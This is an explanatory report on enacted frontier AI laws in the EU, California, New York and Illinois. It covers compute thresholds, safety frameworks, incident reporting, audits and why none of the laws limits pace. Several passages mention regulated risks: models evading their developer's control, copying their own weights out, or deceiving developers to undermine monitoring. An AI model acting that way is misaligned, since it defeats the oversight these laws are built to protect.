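# Why enacted frontier AI laws set safety minimums and disclosure duties instead of limits on pace

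## Safety floors, disclosure duties and limits on pace

Frontier AI laws impose duties on companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. By early December 2026, four had been enacted: the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Together they require developers to assess severe risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. None of them limits how capable a model may be, how much computing may go into it, or how soon the next one may follow.

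Few governments elsewhere have gone even this far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that only one, the EU, legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The sample excluded the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

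People disagree about why legislators set safety minimums and disclosure duties instead of limiting the pace of AI development, and loose vocabulary makes the disagreement worse. "Guardrails," for example, can mean a duty to publish a test result or a ban on running the test. Clear discussion requires distinguishing five kinds of rule.

### Five kinds of rule

A *safety floor* is a minimum safety duty that a developer must meet however fast it advances. The EU AI Act contains one. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists risk assessment and mitigation among the duties of companies that provide the most advanced models. A company that releases a model every month must do the same assessment for each model as a company that releases one every three years.

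A *disclosure duty* requires a developer to publish, or report to an authority, information about a model, a safety plan or an incident. For example, California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The law's full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a *safety framework*, a written plan for finding, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to comply with it. Publication is a disclosure duty, and compliance is a safety floor, though each developer decides how strict its plan is. If a developer's plan says it will stop training a model that shows a certain dangerous ability, and it continues anyway, the state can seek a penalty. But the developer may rewrite the plan, provided it publishes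 the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore lets California enforce a commitment to pause, but not require developers to make one.

A *conditional prohibition* bans training, using or releasing a model only if it fails a stated risk test. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 contained one, which kept large developers from deploying any frontier model whose risk of causing critical harm was unreasonable.

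A *halt power* lets an authority suspend, restrict or withdraw a particular model after finding a danger or a breach. Article 93 of the EU AI Act, for example, lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A halt power has no effect until officials use it, whereas a conditional prohibition binds developers from the start and requires them to judge their own models against the law's test.

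A *limit on pace* restricts how large or capable the next model may be, or how soon it may come, even if the developer meets every safety duty. A conditional prohibition or a halt power can delay a model, perhaps for a long time, but it is not a limit on pace, because a developer whose models keep meeting the safety requirements may go as fast as it likes. No enacted frontier law contains a limit on pace. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought to Congress in September 2026, would impose one.

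### Four forms of a limit on pace

The simplest limit on pace is a *compute cap*, a fixed ceiling on the computing that may go into one model. A *moratorium* stops an activity until a date or an event, and it need not act on models directly. For example, a bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from AI's dangers. A *ban on a class of capability* prohibits any model, whatever its size, that can do a specified thing. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary of their September bill, proposes to outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

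The fourth form, a *licence*, requires official permission for each model and is harder to classify. It limits pace only if officials may refuse a developer that has met every safety duty, for example because labour markets need time to adjust. If permission follows automatically once the model passes its tests, the licence amounts to a conditional prohibition administered by an agency.

The September bill combines several of these. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. The pause and the ban on superintelligence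 are plainly limits on pace, but the approval step may not be, because Sanders and Casar tie the department's model reviews to "safe and secure development and deployment". Under that wording, a developer with a safe model would have a strong claim to approval.

### Training compute, and why 10^25 and 10^26 appear in statutes

All four enacted laws determine which models they cover by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point.

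A model consists of a very large set of numerical weights. Training feeds it text in small pieces, called tokens, and adjusts the weights so that its predictions improve. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The six comes from about two operations per weight to make each prediction and about four more to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or very nearly 10^25 operations.

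Legislators worry about capability, but they count the computing operations used in training to decide which models a law covers. SB 53 suggests why. It requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria because a company plans and pays for a training run in advance, while nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. It does less well on the third because outsiders usually have to estimate a company's compute from whatever the company reveals.

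The thresholds are round numbers, set near the amount of compute used to train the most advanced models at the time of drafting. The European Commission says 10^25 is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced so far, and puts the cost of training one in the tens of millions. In the United States, 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used it to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois all use its threshold and wording, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". All three count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

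Both thresholds can become outdated. As hardware gets cheaper, more models exceed them, and better algorithms can make a model dangerous even if it falls below them. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission itself amends the EU threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, whereas California's department can only recommend a change to the legislature. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks that call for further legislation.

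### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

The two thresholds look close together on paper and are not:

10^26 ÷ 10^25 = 10

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would do 4 × 10^19 operations a second in total. It would reach 10^25 operations in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days, and 10^26 in about 29 days.

A *compute threshold* triggers duties but does not set a maximum. For example, a company with revenue above $500 million, operating in the EU and all three states, might train three models in turn with 3 × 10^25, 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27 operations. The first model exceeds the European threshold but not the American one, so the company owes the EU's extra duties and none of the states' frontier duties. The second exceeds both, which adds the state duties. The third uses ten times as much compute as the second but adds no new duties,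 and neither would another tenfold increase.

Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the administrative costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version, has a matching clause, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing. A company can meet these conditions by paying and filing the statement, which must give names, addresses, owners and contact persons but no information about the model.

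The September bill also uses a threshold of 10^25. In Europe, a developer that passes 10^25 must notify the Commission and assess risks. But under the House version of the bill, a developer could not train a system that large at all while the pause lasted, so the threshold would act as a compute cap for that period.

### The enacted laws

| Law | Enacted | Takes effect | Compute threshold | Kinds of rule |
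|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | above 10^25 | Safety floors, disclosure duties, halt power |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | above 10^26 | Disclosure duties, duty to follow one's own safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | above 10^26 | As California, plus the filing condition |
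| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | above 10^26 | As New York, plus annual independent audits |

The state laws place their heaviest duties on *large frontier developers*, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York has two dates because Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature were still bargaining when she signed. She made her signature conditional on later amendments, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the second act repealed and replaced the first. Illinois staggered its duties and was the first state to require audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

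### Three outcomes to explain

"Why is there no speed limit?" sounds like one question. The drafting history contains at least three.

The bills that became law never included a cap on pace, such as a ceiling on compute or a schedule for releases. The question is therefore why they lacked one from the start.

Conditional prohibitions, by contrast, did not survive in either California or New York. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Hochul signed New York's version in December 2025, and the March amendments repealed the prohibition about three months later. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, text from California's enacted law replaced much of the original act.

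The floors that remained were also weakened. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for each later violation from $30 million to $3 million. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. But Illinois strengthened a floor by adding its audits a little over three months after New York's cuts, so an explanation for weakened floors also has to allow for this exception.

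An explanation may fit one of these outcomes but not another. A trade group's objection can explain why a clause was deleted, but it can explain why a clause was never written only if the drafters expected the objection. A constitutional obstacle to capping compute might explain why there is no cap, but not why a fine fell by 90 percent.

There are four competing explanations for why these laws don't limit pace. The first is that developers and trade associations lobbied legislators and governors until they removed the costlier provisions. A California State Assembly committee analysis, for example, lists the Chamber of Progress as an opponent of SB 53. The second is that constitutional limits, the EU's treaty powers and the threat of *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law, left drafters few options. The third is that governments feared that slowing their own developers might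 let China or a neighbouring state take the lead. The fourth is that legislators chose to start with disclosure on the merits. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls this "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as a way to gather evidence for later regulation.

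## What the EU AI Act requires of the largest models

The EU AI Act is the oldest of the four laws and the only one that gives officials the power to order a halt. It places light duties on all providers of general-purpose models and heavier duties on those whose models carry *systemic risk*. A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that comes from the most capable models and can spread through the products that use them. The first duty can fall due before training ends.

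### Classification, notification and documentation

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. Under Article 52, the provider of a model above that threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to prove this, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the class. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A provider that disputes a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

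A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this early, because training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, according to the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law), which the law firm Pinsent Masons cites. The two weeks may therefore begin before the training run does. Article 52 gives the Commission no power to refuse the training run, and the provider can carry on without waiting for a reply.

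Article 53 sets documentation duties for providers of all general-purpose models, which the European Commission takes to mean any model that can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date and show it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also inform the companies that build products on the model, publish a summary of the training content and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation unless the model carries systemic risk, according to the *Code of Practice Explorer*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. These duties take staff time but don't limit the model's size.

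### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

Article 55 contains the heavier duties. A provider must evaluate its model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, so this duty covers more than release.

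The article does not settle how much risk is too much. A provider that finds a danger and halves it has mitigated the risk, but cannot tell from the article whether it may go ahead. Article 56 leaves such details to codes of practice. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard that still goes far beyond what the industry was doing.

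The chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) begins by requiring a safety framework. The provider must complete it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. During training, the provider runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of compute or a stage of development. If the results are worrying, it must investigate further. It must also carry out a full assessment before release, whatever those tests show.

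That assessment starts from a list of risks, four of which are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm might occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

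The provider also commits to protecting the model's weights, unless anyone can already download a more capable model. If its model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must file a first report within two days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company), ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

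### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The decision on whether to go ahead comes between the estimate and the release. It is the step in the EU's rules that comes closest to stopping a model during training.

The provider first divides each risk into tiers, which it must define by measurable model capabilities. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached. The provider's framework also describes the safeguards each tier would require. The provider then compares its test results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin that must allow for tests that understated the model's abilities, abilities that appear after testing, and users who get around the safeguards. Suppose a provider sets a threshold at completing half of a set of expert hacking tasks, and its new model completes 45 percent. If the provider's earlier tests tended to give results ten points too low, it should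 treat the model as over the threshold.

A model that crosses a tier's threshold may still be acceptable, because the safeguards for that tier may reduce the risk enough. But if the provider finds the risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, Measure 4.2 of the Code bars it from proceeding with the model's development, release or use until the risk is acceptable. The provider must keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary, then add safety or security measures and repeat the whole assessment. The Code sets no time limit on this process, so a provider that cannot find an effective safeguard cannot proceed with the model.

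This is in effect a conditional prohibition, and in one respect it is broader than New York's original clause, which covered only deployment. Its weakness is that each provider writes its own test. The Code requires the provider to justify its criteria and keep its framework at least in line with the state of the art, but it sets no maximum level of risk for all providers. A provider can also change its risk tiers if it records the changes and the reasons for them. In principle, two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions and both comply with the Code.

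Officials may also not see the provider's reasoning until the model goes on the market. By then, the provider must send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and names the conditions under which the justification would fail. If the office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days later, provided that the provider sends an interim report without delay. The provider does not need the Commission's approval before customers can use the model.

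### Signatories and the companies outside the Code

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, was not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

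A company that stays out of the Code must still comply with the Act. Under *Article 55*, a provider that does not adhere to a code or a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It does not have to follow the Code's particular method, including the written promise not to proceed. If such a provider went ahead with a model that its own staff considered too dangerous, the Commission could argue that the company had failed to mitigate the risk, but it would have to base its case on the article's general wording.

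The European Commission confirms that a company may withdraw its signature from the Code at any time. Because the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance, a signatory that departs from it does not automatically break the law, and the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act itself.

### Evaluations, withdrawals and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU has since rescheduled several duties for high-risk systems, which fall under a separate part of the Act. The enforcement date for general-purpose models did not move. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

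Under *Article 92*, the European Commission can now evaluate a model itself if the provider's documents do not settle whether the provider is complying, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did.

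Article 93 lets the European Commission request mitigation measures if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and the article's only condition for this is that the step be necessary and appropriate. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request. The AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue, and if the provider offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

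For most models, these powers come into play after release, but the implementing regulation contains an exception that can apply earlier. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission may order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. It cannot act on the risk alone and also needs a finding of infringement, though only a *prima facie* one, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show that the provider has broken a duty.

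Fines can reach 3 percent of global annual turnover. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that comes to $15 million, fifteen times New York's maximum for a first violation. The provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before any fine, and the Commission must act within five years of the conduct.

The enforcement the Commission has described so far is informal. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that the AI Office has been receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since August 2025. The Commission calls these dialogues a first tool of choice and says its formal powers are for cases where they are not enough. The notice mentions no fine, recall or formal evaluation of any model, but it was written for the changeover and doesn't show what happened in the months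 after. Complaints may bring cases sooner. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites companies that build on a model to report its provider for suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55.

### How near these powers come to a limit on pace

A provider could release a model every six months, each trained with three times the compute of the last, and comply with the Act throughout, as long as it assessed every model and found the risks acceptable on defensible grounds. After two years, its newest model would have used 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as much compute as the first.

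Article 93 would change little for this provider. The article's strongest measures apply to a particular model on the EU market, which fits the act's treaty basis in the single market. A provider that withdraws a model from Europe can still sell it in the United States and train its successor. If the successor is also dangerous, the Commission has to make a new case against it. Repeated withdrawals would cost a company a lot of European revenue and might persuade it to slow down, but that would be a commercial decision.

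The acceptance step comes closer to a limit on pace. If capabilities grow faster than safeguards, a company that applies Measure 4.2 honestly can move no faster than its safety research allows. The measure covers development, so this restraint applies to training as well as sales. When safeguards lag far behind, it could slow a company more than a generous compute cap would. But a breakthrough in safeguards would lift the restraint at once, even if people still thought AI development was too fast.

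The Code requires companies to tell officials something about pace. In its framework, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. Its Model Reports must describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ from current ones. Any new scaling laws it discovers (regularities that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute) may also belong in the report if they suggest new ways to improve models. The AI Office can therefore learn, for example, that a company expects a dangerous capability by next spring. It gets no power to postpone that date, but it can press the company to have safeguards ready.

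### Models in training and models that stay inside the company

Article 2 of the Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, along with research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

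This exclusion is in some tension with the duties to notify during training and to mitigate risks from development, but they fit together fairly well for a model that is on its way to the EU market. The provider must notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the threshold. If it has signed the Code, it must also test at its trigger points and apply the acceptance step while training continues. On that reading, the exclusion protects experiments and prototypes but does not let a company postpone all its safety work until launch.

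A model that a company never sells can still fall under the Act if the company uses it internally. The European Commission's guidelines count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also cites Recital 97, which says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it, and Article 2 plainly exempts development before release.

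Suppose a company trains a model with 10^27 operations and uses it only to write code and run experiments for the next model. The company can argue that this is research before release. The Commission can answer that the work is essential to the products the company sells, or that Recital 97 settles the matter. The text supports both sides, and the Commission would probably have to win the argument before it could demand an assessment. If the company has signed the Code and later sells a successor in Europe, it must provide a Model Report for the successor, possibly after it has finished using the unsold model. The report must describe the successor's training method and say whether the company has used the successor itself to develop other models.

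## What California, New York and Illinois require

The three state laws share most of their wording. Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois largely followed it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same "core regulatory template" in all three.

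### Whom SB 53 covers

Under the enacted text on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a frontier model or starts training one intending to use more than 10^26 operations, so its duties can begin on the first day of a training run. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights. Only large frontier developers must produce the safety framework and the risk summaries.

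The revenue test for a large frontier developer counts affiliates, so a big company cannot avoid it by placing its models in a small subsidiary. But the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing company can pass the threshold a while before the heavier duties apply. A start-up that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would face only the lighter duties until January 2028, no matter how powerful the models it trained before then.

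### The definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 concerns *catastrophic risk*, which it defines with numbers. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model must threaten to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

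- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many harms. If a model steals $2 million from each of 1,000 companies, the total loss is $2 billion, but none of the thefts comes near the threshold if each is a separate incident. A cyberattack in which criminals direct the model at every step may also fall outside the definition, because humans are supervising it. The law also excludes information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in share value. Harmful manipulation, one of the four compulsory risks in the EU's Code of Practice, is not on California's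 list. New York and Illinois use the same definition and numbers.

### A plan the developer writes and must then follow

SB 53 lists ten topics that a safety framework must address. The developer must describe how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. Other topics include outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, internal governance, and the risk that a model the company uses internally will get around oversight.

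The law requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but leaves the approach up to the developer. It sets no threshold, names no test and does not define an adequate safeguard. The California State Assembly committee analysis called this "a very light-touch approach". Two companies can both comply even if one classes a model as dangerous once it completes 30 percent of a set of expert hacking tasks and the other waits for 80 percent.

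Once a company has adopted its framework, however, the law requires the company to follow it. Suppose the first company promises not to release any model that scores above 30 percent until an outside team has tested the safeguards. If its next model scores 35 percent and is released without that test, the company has broken the law and faces a penalty, even though the second company could lawfully release an identical model.

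This gives lawyers a reason to write vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones. Publishing the plans creates some pressure to be precise, because journalists, customers and rival companies can compare them. The law also forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

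A developer must review its framework at least once a year and may rewrite it. It has 30 days after making a material change to publish the revised framework, and nothing in the text requires it to publish before acting on the change. A company could apparently raise its threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new framework three weeks later. It would still have to summarise its risk assessment on the day of release, and it could not claim in the meantime to be following the old version.

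In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature declares that it intends to create more transparency, but acknowledges that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York's legislature adopted almost the same sentence.

### Transparency reports and models used inside the company

In the transparency report that accompanies a new model, every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. It may include all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with their models.

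Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The transparency report is due only when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A company that keeps a model for its own staff does not have to produce one. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

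California's law plainly covers a model that a company uses only to build its successor, while the EU's law is less clear. The duty is modest. The office receives a summary of the company's own assessment, the public cannot obtain that summary under the state's records law, and the act gives the office no power to order the company to stop using the model.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

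A frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or injury results;
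- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer may have nothing to report under California's SB 53, whereas a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would have to report a serious breach. The only SB 53 incident that can serve as an early warning is the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, and the developer can report it only after detecting the deception.

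Members of the public can also report incidents. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

SB 53's whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer poses a specific and substantial danger or has broken the act, it may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made the report every month and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee proves in court that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the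 employee anyway. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for these risks must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53's civil penalties reach $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for them. A large developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so SB 53 sets no fine if they fail to report. The main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois have the same gap.

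### What New York changes

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, cuts the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first, so a developer cannot gain time by delaying its determination.

The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act gives the department broad powers to make and enforce rules. The office may consider requiring further reporting or publication, such as having companies send it their frameworks or more information after an incident. New York could add these disclosure duties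 without another vote in the legislature. But the rulemaking clause covers only rules that implement the act and requirements about information, so the office would have little basis for setting a maximum level of risk, and less for limiting model size.

New York also requires somewhat more of the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten topics. Under New York's law, a developer needs the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months, whereas under California's it can set the schedule itself.

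New York's disclosure statement is mostly about ownership. A privately held company must name everyone who has owned 5 percent or more of it at any time in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only those who own at least half. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. At $1,000 a day, the penalty for a full year without a filing would be $365,000, plus the company's unpaid share of the office's costs.

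The maximum penalty for a first violation of the main duties is the same as California's, and the maximum for later violations is three times as high. The act has no whistleblower section. It exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research on AI.

### What Illinois adds

Illinois's SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The law forbids the developer and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

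The company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the act. To protect its secrets, it may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

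The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and with its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough or whether the model is safe. In the hacking example, the auditor would report a deviation by the company that promised an outside test above 30 percent and skipped it, but the company with a threshold of 80 percent could release a model that scored 75 percent and receive a clean report.

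Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift away from relying on companies' own accounts of their compliance. This helps enforcement, because an Attorney General who reads only what a company publishes may never learn that it broke a promise. But an unfavorable audit does not suspend a model. The state would still have to sue, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York. Failing to get an audit is itself a violation.

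Illinois takes the 72-hour deadline and the disclosure statement from New York, but requires companies to renew the statement every year. It takes the whistleblower section from California, but omits the rules on legal fees and the burden of proof. It also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable. A developer may comply by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that standard includes comparable independent audits.

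Cities cannot add their own limits. Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, and California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### California's voluntary verifiers

California has no audit duty like Illinois's. SB 53 once contained one that would have begun in 2030, but late amendments removed it, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that set standards for auditors.

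California's SB 813 creates a state designation, "independent verification organization", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A designated auditor may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the findings, and the company cannot control the auditor's conclusions. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the enacted text.

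Section 8898.4 expressly leaves developers free to build, deploy and operate models without hiring a verifier, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The main incentive in the text concerns lawsuits. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, the company's audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, although it doesn't settle the case. A company that expects to be sued might therefore decide to pay for an audit.

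AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that it was enacted on the same day as SB 813. A 2025 California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version noted that the bill did not require audits or specify how auditors should conduct them.

These laws may matter most alongside Illinois's. Illinois will require audits from January 2028, and California must have its criteria ready by that month. An organization that California designates could sell the audits Illinois requires if it also meets Illinois's rules on independence and competence.

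### The duties side by side

SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors, so the table covers only the three laws that impose duties on developers.

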